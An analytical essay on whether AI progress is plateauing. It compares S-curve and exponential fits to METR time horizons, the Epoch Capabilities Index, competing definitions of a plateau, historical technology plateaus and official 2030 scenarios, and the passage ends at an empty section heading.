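Ge and colleagues support this account with a theorem about *k* S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart. Performance is the product

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α),

where *x* is time and α is at least 2. The result follows from what each curve does before and after its inflection point:

1. Long before its inflection, each curve is close to an exponential that grows at rate 1. All *k* of them together grow at rate *k*, so early performance is proportional to e^(*kx*).
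2. When the first curve levels off, it stops contributing growth, and the rate falls towards *k* − 1. Each later inflection removes about one more unit.
3. After the last inflection, every curve is near its ceiling and performance can at most quadruple.

Between the first inflection and the last, performance is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(*k* − *x*/α)²).

Differentiating the exponent gives a growth rate of *k* − *x*/α, which falls linearly to zero. The table below shows an example with three curves and α = 4.

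| Time | Curve with its inflection at the end of the period | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | First | 16.3 |
| 4 to 8 | Second | 11.5 |
| 8 to 12 | Third | 5.8 |
| 12 to 16 | None | 1.0 |

The slowdown is obvious with only three curves, but with ten the growth rate would fall by only about a tenth between one inflection and the next, and an observer with noisy data could easily mistake it for a constant. Staggered S-curves can therefore resemble an exponential for a long time. The paper's formula for the middle phase bends downward on a logarithmic plot, although the paper calls this phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration.

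The theorem is hard to apply to METR's data because its assumptions only allow the growth rate to fall, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. It treats every technology as growing at full speed from the beginning, as if reasoning had already been driving progress in 2019.

The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted doesn't have this defect, because it multiplies the base model by 1 + γ₂*r*. While *r* is tiny, that factor is almost 1 and adds almost no growth. As reasoning improves, the factor rises and growth speeds up, then slows again as *r* nears its ceiling. The fitted formula can therefore match a faster trend since 2024, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The formula and the theorem both imply that growth stops after the last S-curve unless a new one begins. If new S-curves begin regularly, the long-run trend could stay exponential, as in the earlier example of hardware technologies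 A, B and C.

### Testing the fitted curves

In the paper's main numerical comparison, the single logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has one of 340. With horizons in minutes, these correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the researchers scored both curves on the raw horizons, which gives almost all the weight to the most recent models. Predicting 150 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes adds 400 to the total squared error. Predicting four seconds for a model with a horizon of two seconds adds only about a thousandth, even though this prediction is off by a factor of two and the first is off by only 13%.

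Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve's parameters to minimise this score, while METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" because the fitting methods differ. The logistic curve also has three parameters, while the exponential has two.

The researchers' formula with two S-curves becomes the single logistic curve when γ₂ is zero, so it should fit at least as well if both are fitted the same way. But its error was 204, more than seven times the logistic curve's, because the researchers fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. If a change of method can produce a sevenfold difference between two such closely related curves, a twelvefold difference between the logistic and the exponential is weak evidence about the shape of progress. A fair test would fit the logistic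 and the exponential in the same way and compare their predictions for later models.

On the original tasks, METR's revised figures are 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve is typically off by only about five minutes, so its value at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, should be near 100 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

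Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, which were used for the logistic fit. METR published that estimate in December 2025, so a model outside the sample had apparently passed the fit's ceiling before the paper came out. The estimate alone was not decisive, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Opus 4.6 provides a stronger test, although METR measured it only on the revised tasks. The revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives 310 minutes, which is less than half of Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours and slightly below the bottom of its confidence interval. Mythos Preview's horizon was above 16 hours, about three times the adjusted ceiling. The logistic curve with its inflection in June 2025 has therefore failed, even allowing for the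 change of tasks.

The version with two S-curves held up longer. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubling every 197 days gives between ten and eleven hours at the reasoning curve's inflection in June 2026. The base model's curve would be mostly flat by then, so the total could little more than double, which suggests a ceiling around 20 hours. This table compares the ceilings with exponential forecasts for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Those forecasts also start from 320 minutes.

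| Curve | Horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 3 at most (5 on the revised tasks) |
| Two S-curves | about 20 at most |
| Doubling every 197 days | 14 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 24 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 49 |
| Reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra | about 40 |

The reported figure is based on a 40-hour working week. It comes from a press account and another new set of tasks, so comparisons with it may be off by more than a factor of two. If it is roughly right, the two S-curves forecast too little progress, and the forecast from the original seven-month doubling time was also too low, by almost a factor of three. The closest forecast assumed that the fast rate since 2024 would continue. The record so far is therefore evidence against both an early plateau and a single constant rate since 2019.

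### Whether growth needs new breakthroughs

None of this refutes the paper's more interesting claim, that sustained growth requires new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if breakthroughs stopped. A horizon above their ceiling could mean that they underestimated how far reasoning could go, that another technology had begun to contribute, or that S-curves are the wrong description of progress.

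METR's data give the claim some support, since progress was slow before reasoning models appeared and fast afterwards. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of about five minutes 14 months later. However, something other than reasoning was apparently raising horizons again by June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is on the paper's list of frontier models, and it came out three months before o1-preview.

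AI assistance with AI research might count as a further curve. In November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. One could call this the next breakthrough, or just a more efficient way of doing the same research.

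That freedom makes the claim hard to test. Someone who waits to see growth continue before deciding what counts as a breakthrough can explain any outcome. To test the claim, researchers would need to specify beforehand which advances count, then check whether growth slows in periods without one. The data do not allow this yet, because the period since 2019 contains only one widely agreed change of the right size, and it happened while budgets and data were growing and methods were improving.

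### A second measure of ability

Epoch AI maintains a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* study, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both. As in METR's formula, the expected score depends on the gap between ability and difficulty,

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

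where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Nguyen and Fithian note the main trade-off. The index can draw on many more tests than METR's horizons, but its points have no natural meaning, whereas a horizon is in hours.

The index looks roughly like two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of just under eight points a year. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, so the index did not level off after the inflection date of the single logistic curve.

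The latest trend depends on whether one counts unreleased models. In its report on Anthropic, METR used the company's own version of the index and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one can still argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out, but those models are the hardest for outsiders to check.

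### Why a straight line on an index is ambiguous

An index with a logarithmic scale, such as a chess rating, can rise by a fixed number of points a year when the underlying growth is exponential. If every ten points triple a model's odds of completing a certain task, a model that starts with one success for every nine failures would complete 10% of attempts at first, then 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% after successive ten-point gains. If it gained ten points a year, its index score would rise in a straight line, its success rate would follow an S-curve and its odds would grow exponentially.

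METR's horizons work in much the same way. Its formula uses log *h* in place of ability, so a steady gain in ability is the same trend as an exponentially growing horizon. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating each model's ability from its successes and failures. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's logarithmic horizons, and closer to them than the improved horizon estimates that allow for the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes were. They suspect that METR's plot may in effect show this general ability, labelled in hours.

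But a straight line on the index doesn't prove exponential growth in ability either. Exponentiating the index turns the line into an exponential, squaring it turns the line into a parabola, and both keep the models in the same order. Nothing in the test results shows which version measures "true" ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about exponential improvement or plateaus require an interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. He thinks no existing measure of AI ability has this property.

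Two reasonable scales for a model's ability, its success rate per step and the length of task it can complete, can differ greatly. Suppose a task consists of *n* equally difficult steps and a model completes each with probability *p*. It completes them all with probability *p*^*n*, which equals one half when *n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
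| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |

Accuracy rises by half a percentage point and then by a quarter of a point, which looks like the end of an S-curve, but the length of task doubles each time. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others describing this effect in language models. Real tasks are less simple because a good model can notice and fix its mistakes. Task length is still a reasonable measure for someone who wants to delegate long projects, though accuracy matters more to someone who needs each step to be correct.

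A claim of exponential growth in hours is therefore meaningful for the length of certain software tasks, but not for intelligence or ability in general. Claims that progress has stopped depend less on the scale, because rescaling that keeps the models in the same order can change how a rising line curves but cannot make it flat. If the best models had stopped improving at these tasks after mid-2025, METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index would both have levelled off, but neither had by the autumn of 2026.

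## Plateaus defined by the rate of progress

A metric that has stopped rising is flat on any scale. But people often say that a technology has plateaued while it is still improving, meaning that it improves more slowly than it used to or that each improvement costs more. A technology can meet one of these rate-based definitions years before it meets the other.

### Five definitions

The strictest definition requires that nobody has set a new record for a given number of years, *k*. If *M*(*t*) is the best performance achieved by year *t*, the technology is on a plateau when

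*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − *k*).

The flat periods in the Step And Wait model are plateaus in this sense. So are most of those in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's survey for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

A looser definition sets a threshold for the growth rate. If *P*(*t*) is performance in year *t* and θ is the threshold, a plateau is any period in which

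*P*(*t*)/*P*(*t* − 1) − 1 < θ.

The result depends heavily on θ. If θ is 30% a year, computing was on a plateau from 1975 to 1985, even though Nordhaus's figures imply that computation per dollar grew by about 23% a year, or eightfold over the decade. Solar modules, whose cost fell by about 10% a year after 1980, would have been on a plateau that whole time. AI Impacts came close to this definition when it counted two slowdowns in particle accelerators as plateaus, but it did not set a threshold.

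Another definition uses absolute gains. Let *G*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1). The technology is past its inflection when *G*(*t*) is smaller than the largest earlier gain. Ge and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to AI time horizons, use this definition when they write that progress "plateaus once the last inflection point has been crossed". This definition places the plateau early, since a technology on a logistic curve can still double its performance after the inflection.

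Forecasters who care about a broken trend may prefer to measure the shortfall. If *T*(*t*) is the level that the earlier trend implies and *s* is the shortfall they are willing to tolerate, a plateau begins when

*P*(*t*) < (1 − *s*) × *T*(*t*).

Official scenarios for AI mostly work this way, because they describe progress as slower or faster than current trends.

The remaining definition compares progress with its inputs. If *E*(*t*) is an input such as computation or research effort, a plateau begins when *G*(*t*)/*E*(*t*) starts to fall. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide the growth rate, rather than the absolute gain, by the number of researchers. They call the result research productivity but do not describe its decline as a plateau. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures how much test accuracy AI models gain from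 each tenfold increase in computation.

### One series, several dates

The values in this table are invented. The metric doubles for three years, rises by a fixed amount for three more, and then stops.

| Year | Metric | Gain | Growth rate | Doubling trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 50% | 16 |
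| 5 | 16 | 4 | 33% | 32 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 | 25% | 64 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 128 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 256 |

The metric falls below its doubling trend in year 4, and its growth drops below 30% in year 6. It stops improving in year 7, which is also when the absolute gain first shrinks. In year 5, the technology gained at least as much as in any earlier year but was at half the level its early trend implied, so an optimistic and a pessimistic account of its progress could both be correct.

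Small changes to a definition also move the date of the plateau. A growth threshold of 60% puts it in year 4, and one of 20% puts it in year 7. Absolute gains stop growing in year 4 but do not shrink until year 7, so the inflection could be in either year. The shortfall depends on which years set the trend. Someone who began measuring in year 3 would have seen a steady gain of 4 a year and nothing unusual until year 7.

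When a plateau begins also depends on the scale used for the metric. Researchers might report the metric's logarithm, as a chess rating in effect does, or its square. The table gives the first year that meets each definition on each scale, with the early trend redrawn for that scale.

| Definition | Original metric | Logarithm | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new record for one year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
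| Growth below 30% | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Gain smaller than an earlier gain | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Below the early trend | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the first and last rows give the same date on every scale. Measuring growth rates and absolute gains requires a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful, and Lewis thinks no existing measure of AI ability provides one.

Requiring a condition to hold for a minimum time delays the announcement of a plateau. If the minimum is three consecutive years, an observer would announce a plateau in year 6 using the trend and in year 8 using the growth rate, but would still be waiting in year 8 using records. If the minimum is too short, ordinary gaps between improvements count as plateaus. Optical storage typically went almost eleven years between improvements, so a three-year rule would have placed it on a plateau for most of its history.

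For the input-based definition, suppose research effort was one unit in year 1 and doubled every year after. The percentage growth per unit of effort falls from year 2 onward, even though the technology is still doubling on schedule then. The absolute gain per unit of effort falls from year 4 onward, and the gain per doubling of effort does not fall until year 7. All three are reasonable measures of returns to research, but they place the start of the decline up to five years apart in a series of only nine values.

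A real case has the same ambiguity. The time horizon of about 40 hours reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra was slightly below METR's trend since 2024, but almost three times the value expected from the trend since 2019.

### Plateaus in eleven technologies

Heninger's survey used eleven data series, ranging from the fuel efficiency of tractors to the energy of particle accelerators. It found 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. In the table, a plus sign marks a plateau that was still ongoing when the data ended.

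| Technology | Start of each plateau and its length in years |
|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of tractors | 1940 (30+) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10+) |
| Highest altitude reached by people | 1935 (16), 1970 (53+) |
| Land speed record | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 (27) |
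| Particle accelerator energy | 1935 (5), 1960 (20), slowdowns only |
| Brightest artificial light | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Fibre-optic capacity times distance | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 (45) |

These lengths imply that the technologies spent about 45% of the time on plateaus. Because at least three plateaus had not yet ended, the true average length is somewhat longer than 21 years.

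The figures are rough because Heninger looked for visible changes in each series, without statistical analysis, a fixed threshold or a minimum duration. Someone else might merge two plateaus or overlook one. The choice of technologies may also exaggerate how common plateaus are. Some of the series came from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal, and the rest from AI Impacts' earlier search for sudden jumps in progress. A jump looks most sudden after a long flat period, so that search could easily have favoured technologies that had stagnated.

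None of the series measures computing power. The closest is fibre-optic communication, which had one five-year pause in a 25-year record. The survey is decent evidence that decades-long plateaus are common among technologies in general, but it provides little evidence of how often they occur in computing.

It also provides little evidence about young technologies. The series for light starts in 1936, for bridges in 1900 and for structures in 1950, because earlier data were sparse or showed no clear trend. The laser is the main exception. In their first 16 years or so, lasers raised the peak brightness of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude, or one doubling about every six months. The record then stood for 19 years, so a forecaster who extrapolated that growth in 1976 would have been wrong for almost two decades.

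AI Impacts suggests six possible causes of plateaus:

- A physical limit, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine.
- The exhaustion of a basic design. Sahal called such designs "technological guideposts". Engineers improve the details until they have the best possible version, and progress resumes when someone introduces a new design.
- A limit on the size of the system in which people use the technology.
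- A change in costs. Cheaper fuel, for example, gives farmers less reason to want efficient tractors.
- A shift of research effort to other problems.
- Regulation or other forms of governance.

Only the first two necessarily mean that engineers have run out of ways to improve the existing design. The dates suggest that the others matter. Seven of the nine series with usable data at the time began a plateau between 1935 and 1943, and unrelated technologies are unlikely to have all reached their physical limits in the same nine years. Heninger points to the Second World War, which changed research priorities, and the Depression may also have contributed. But neither can fully explain why the record for bridge spans stood for 45 years.

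A period without improvement is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit. Customers could just as well have wanted something else, in which case progress might resume as soon as they changed their minds.

### How official scenarios draw the line

Governments have begun to plan for a possible plateau in AI, so their advisers have had to describe what one would look like. The most detailed description is in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses evidence up to October 2025 to describe four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues consider all four plausible and do not assign them probabilities.

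In *Progress Stalls*, "capabilities remain largely unchanged". In *Progress Slows*, "incremental gains in the most advanced AI systems deliver continued but slower progress". These phrases are not testable on their own, but the paper also gives two sets of numbers.

One set of scenarios uses the OECD's capability indicators, which rate AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and vision, from 1 to 5 (roughly human level). The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress stalls, the change by 2030 is about zero on all nine. If it slows, AI rises by one level in language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning), and by less than one level in the other five.

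These criteria can be checked in principle, but they are coarse, because a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level. The boundary between the scenarios is also unclear. Two variants of *Progress Stalls* each allow a one-level rise in a single ability, so a rise in one ability can still count as a stall. A rise in four can count as a slowdown, but the paper does not classify a rise in two or three.

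The other set of numbers is more precise. It gives the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

| Kind of task | Length in 2025 | Progress stalls | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 1 day | over 1 month |
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days |
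| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

Hobbs and colleagues modeled a stall by assuming that task lengths would double once more and then level off, and a slowdown by assuming that each doubling would take 30% longer than the one before. They describe the projections as illustrative, but anyone with comparable measurements could check them.

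For software, METR's measurements already allow such a check. Doubling 137 minutes gives about four and a half hours. The 55% adjustment for METR's revised tasks raises that ceiling to about seven hours. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours in the spring of 2026. The software version of *Progress Stalls* was therefore out of date within a few months of publication. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra is close even to the two days in *Progress Slows*. (The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so its days have 24 hours.)

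This comparison shows a weakness in the criteria, which specify a level of performance for 2030 even though a stall concerns the rate of progress. If AI had stopped improving in the autumn of 2026, its performance on software tasks in 2030 would be close to the level for slowed progress, despite almost four years without improvement. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, but their thresholds would not classify that outcome as a stall.

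The assumption behind *Progress Slows* also produces less of a slowdown than its name suggests. If the first doubling takes seven months, *n* doublings take

7 × (1.3^*n* − 1)/0.3 months.

Solving for *n* gives a task length after *t* months of about

137 × (1 + 0.043*t*)^2.64 minutes.

On this path, the growth rate of task lengths falls every year, but the absolute gains keep increasing because the exponent is greater than 1, so there is never an inflection point. If a plateau is defined by a threshold for the growth rate, the path would eventually count as one, but not soon, because task lengths would still be growing by about 50% a year in the fifth year.

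It would also be hard to recognise in its early years. This table compares the path with a constant doubling time of seven months.

| Task length in hours | Months at a constant pace | Months if progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 7 | 7 |
| 9.1 | 14 | 16 |
| 18 | 21 | 28 |
| 37 | 28 | 43 |

After two doublings the paths are only two months apart, which is less than the usual time between a company's major model releases. The difference becomes obvious only after the third or fourth doubling, more than two years after the slowdown began.

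The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, adopts the same four scenarios without the numerical thresholds. In its stall scenario, "Rapid gains observed over recent years halt, and progress plateaus", and AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours but are unreliable and need a lot of support. A reader in 2030 could probably distinguish this scenario from the most optimistic one, in which AI matches remote workers, but would struggle to tell neighbouring scenarios apart.

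Whether a result counts as a slowdown also depends on the success rate required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that, at the current rate of progress, AI will complete software tasks lasting several days with an 80% success rate by 2030. The OECD paper gives two days at a 50% success rate as the outcome if progress slows. The figures are compatible because the success rates differ, but someone who reads in 2030 that AI can do two-day tasks could conclude either that progress had continued or that it had slowed, depending on which document they consulted.

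Both documents use passenger aircraft as their example of a stall. Aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. This is a plateau by any of the five definitions. Their example of a slowdown is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly after that. The metric here is the number of new discoveries, so the gain fell while the total number of known antibiotics kept rising.

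The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses Moore's law, a doubling every two years, as the example of continued progress. That is growth of 41% a year, slower than the 50% that the OECD's method gives for AI in the fifth year of a slowdown. The metrics are very different, but the comparison shows that "slows" and "continues" are relative to a technology's own past pace, not a general standard.

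The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but it ties the slowest group to AI outperforming people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Checking this would require an agreed list of cognitive tasks and a way to weight them. Like the OECD's thresholds, this criterion measures how far AI has got, so it cannot distinguish slow progress from fast progress that ended early.

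Better measurement would help with all of these criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unreliable measurement tools among the main problems for policymakers, and notes that a high score on a programming test does not mean that a model can build working software. A government could make its definition of a stall testable by naming a metric, a minimum duration and the smallest gain that counts as progress. For example, it could call AI stalled if the best time horizon on a fixed set of tasks rose by less than 10% in 18 months. Keeping the tasks fixed would be difficult, since models tend to improve until the tasks are too easy to measure further progress.

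### Diminishing returns without a plateau

Much of the evidence that people cite for an AI plateau concerns the computation needed for progress. The best models keep improving, but each improvement takes far more computation than the last. Whether this counts as a plateau depends on whether the definition includes inputs such as computation.

Suppose that a model's ability rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training computation. Returns diminish steeply, since the second 10 points take ten times as much computation as the first. But if computation grows fivefold every year, roughly its recent pace for the largest models, ability rises by 7 points every year and keeps setting new records. This would still count as a plateau under the input-based definition if gains were measured per unit of computation instead of per tenfold increase. It would also eventually count as one under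 a growth threshold, because 7 points is a shrinking percentage of a rising total. With a threshold of 30%, that would happen once ability passed about 23 points.

Computer chips are the best-documented case. Bloom and colleagues start from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Chip density grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. If diminishing returns alone counted as a plateau, chips would have been on one for almost the entire history of Moore's law, which is a good reason not to define the term that way.

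The pattern also appears outside chips. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and declined in more than 85% of the firms they examined. Across the US economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

These results depend on measuring output in percentage terms. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises performance by a constant proportion, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, slightly too many for a doubling every two years. But even after 22 doublings, the next one adds about four million times as much density as the first. It is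 not surprising that this takes 18 times as many researchers, and each of them now adds far more density in absolute terms.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is usually more useful for forecasting. Someone who extrapolates Moore's law is predicting that density will keep doubling, and wants to know how much effort that will take.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured research output by patents instead of growth and found that firms now produce more patents for each unit of research input. However, the growth of firms after accounting for their patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may file more of them for smaller ideas. Still, the finding weakens the case that researchers are running out of ideas, although growth still requires increasing research input.

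Similar arguments about AI often rely on test scores, which have a maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The paper presents these trends as evidence of diminishing returns. But leading models now score over 90%, so another gain of 16 points is impossible. A model that improves from 44% to 60% makes 29% fewer errors, and one that improves from 88.4% to 92% makes 31% fewer. The second gain is less than a quarter as large in points, but measured by the percentage reduction in errors, progress has not slowed.

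*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* has the same problem in a more mathematical form. It fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and finds that a tenfold increase in computation now adds only one or two percentage points. The gain per tenfold increase is proportional to *C*^(−0.554), where *C* is computation, so each gain is about 28% of the one before. The total score therefore approaches a ceiling, estimated to be near 95%, and the remaining distance to it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase. The score plateaus, but it would look much the same if the models kept improving steadily and the test ran out of questions they could get wrong.

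Diminishing returns make progress more fragile, because it then depends on inputs that may stop growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue falls short of expectations, companies could cut this spending sharply.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, budgets stopped growing and computation increased only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 30% a year by Hobbs and colleagues' estimate. Ability would rise by 1.1 points a year instead of 7. Progress would immediately drop below its earlier trend and pass its inflection point, but models would still set a new record every year.

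If the number of chip researchers had stopped growing and research productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate of chip density would have halved in about ten years. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly partly because the rapid growth in research effort used up the easier ideas sooner. With a constant number of researchers, productivity and the growth rate of chip density would probably both have fallen more slowly.

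## Plateaus defined by the absence of fundamental advances

Under an advance-based definition, a field has plateaued when its engineers only refine an existing design, even if performance doubles every year. Applying this definition requires a judgement about ideas, whereas rate-based definitions all depend on measuring something. Someone who holds the advance-based view can therefore accept every measurement of AI's progress and still say that the field has stalled.

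### Guideposts and paradigms

Devendra Sahal distinguished refining a design from replacing it. In 1981 he used the term *technological guidepost* for a basic design whose performance and cost engineers go on improving. In *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985), he called the paths that development then follows *innovation avenues*. Innovation within an avenue refines the existing design, and replacing that design with a new guidepost opens a new avenue.

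In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) borrowed a similar idea from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and only occasionally replace it. A *technological paradigm* is engineers' shared view of which problems matter and how to solve them. Improvement within that paradigm follows a *trajectory*, and a sharp break usually means that a new paradigm has appeared.

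Sahal's test is whether the basic object has changed, and Dosi's is whether the knowledge behind it has changed. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, illustrate the difference with the pharmaceutical industry. Drugs for the same disease can have very different molecules, so the industry has no basic design comparable to that of the car. But its chemists share a body of knowledge and a way of searching, so they work within a paradigm.

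A change of paradigm also tends to change what engineers try to improve. Dosi and Nelson explain that engineers using valves worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation much more. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, suggest that a break in a trajectory is another sign of a paradigm change. A trajectory should continue even when prices change, so a break probably comes from a change in the underlying knowledge.

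Dosi and Nelson call any advance along a trajectory "normal" technical progress, however large or fast, and reserve "radical" for a change of paradigm. They do not describe normal progress as a plateau, and their leading example, Moore's law, suggests why. It is a trajectory within the semiconductor paradigm, so if refinement alone counts as a plateau, chips were on a plateau for as long as Moore's law held.

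Defining a plateau by the absence of fundamental advances makes more sense as a forecast. AI Impacts listed the exhaustion of a basic design among its causes of stalled progress. If the current design has a limit and nobody has a replacement, the metric will eventually stop rising. Someone who says that a fast-improving field has already plateaued is often predicting a rate-based plateau without saying when it will happen.

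### Six unsolved problems

Bouchard (2025) makes the most explicit argument of this kind about AI in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person. Bouchard lists six problems that researchers must solve first, and claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them:

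- *Hierarchical planning* is breaking a task such as making a sandwich into smaller tasks, which contain smaller ones still.
- *Continual learning* means learning all the time, as people do. Developers currently train a model, stop, and then release it.
- *Learning from video* is difficult because video has no equivalent of words, and a single pixel means nothing.
- *Data efficiency* is the ability to learn from a handful of examples.
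- *Generalisation* is coping with things unlike the training data.
- *Reliability* may mean being right 99.999% of the time instead of 90%, if that is how reliable people are at the task.

To illustrate poor data efficiency, Bouchard cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, which at ten minutes each amount to 18.5 years of play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, far more than any human could play. But AlphaStar dates from 2019 and is not a language model, so the example shows that the problem existed then but provides little evidence about progress since.

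Bouchard also rejects extrapolation, citing the physicist David Deutsch's argument that extending a trend without explaining it is like believing in magic. Bouchard acknowledges that this applies to pessimistic trends too. Extrapolating the lack of progress on the six problems would put their solution centuries away, which is no more sensible than extrapolating test scores. Bouchard concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that guessing a later date is pointless.

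Some prominent researchers hold related views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. In March 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had lost interest in language models and cared more about systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argued after GPT-5's release that enlarging language models alone would not lead to AGI.

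These are claims about what the next stage of progress requires, and none of them implies that current metrics have stopped rising. Bouchard's claim of "no progress" is stronger, and it is hard to defend on reliability. If success falls with task length at the same rate for every model, METR's formula implies that lengthening the time horizon from one hour to 16 hours raises success on 12-minute tasks from 80% to almost 98%. Reaching 99.999% on the same tasks would require a horizon of about 130,000 hours, or 13 more doublings. METR has no data on such extremes, but the calculation shows how a model can make substantial progress on a problem and still be far from solving it.

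### The case for refinement

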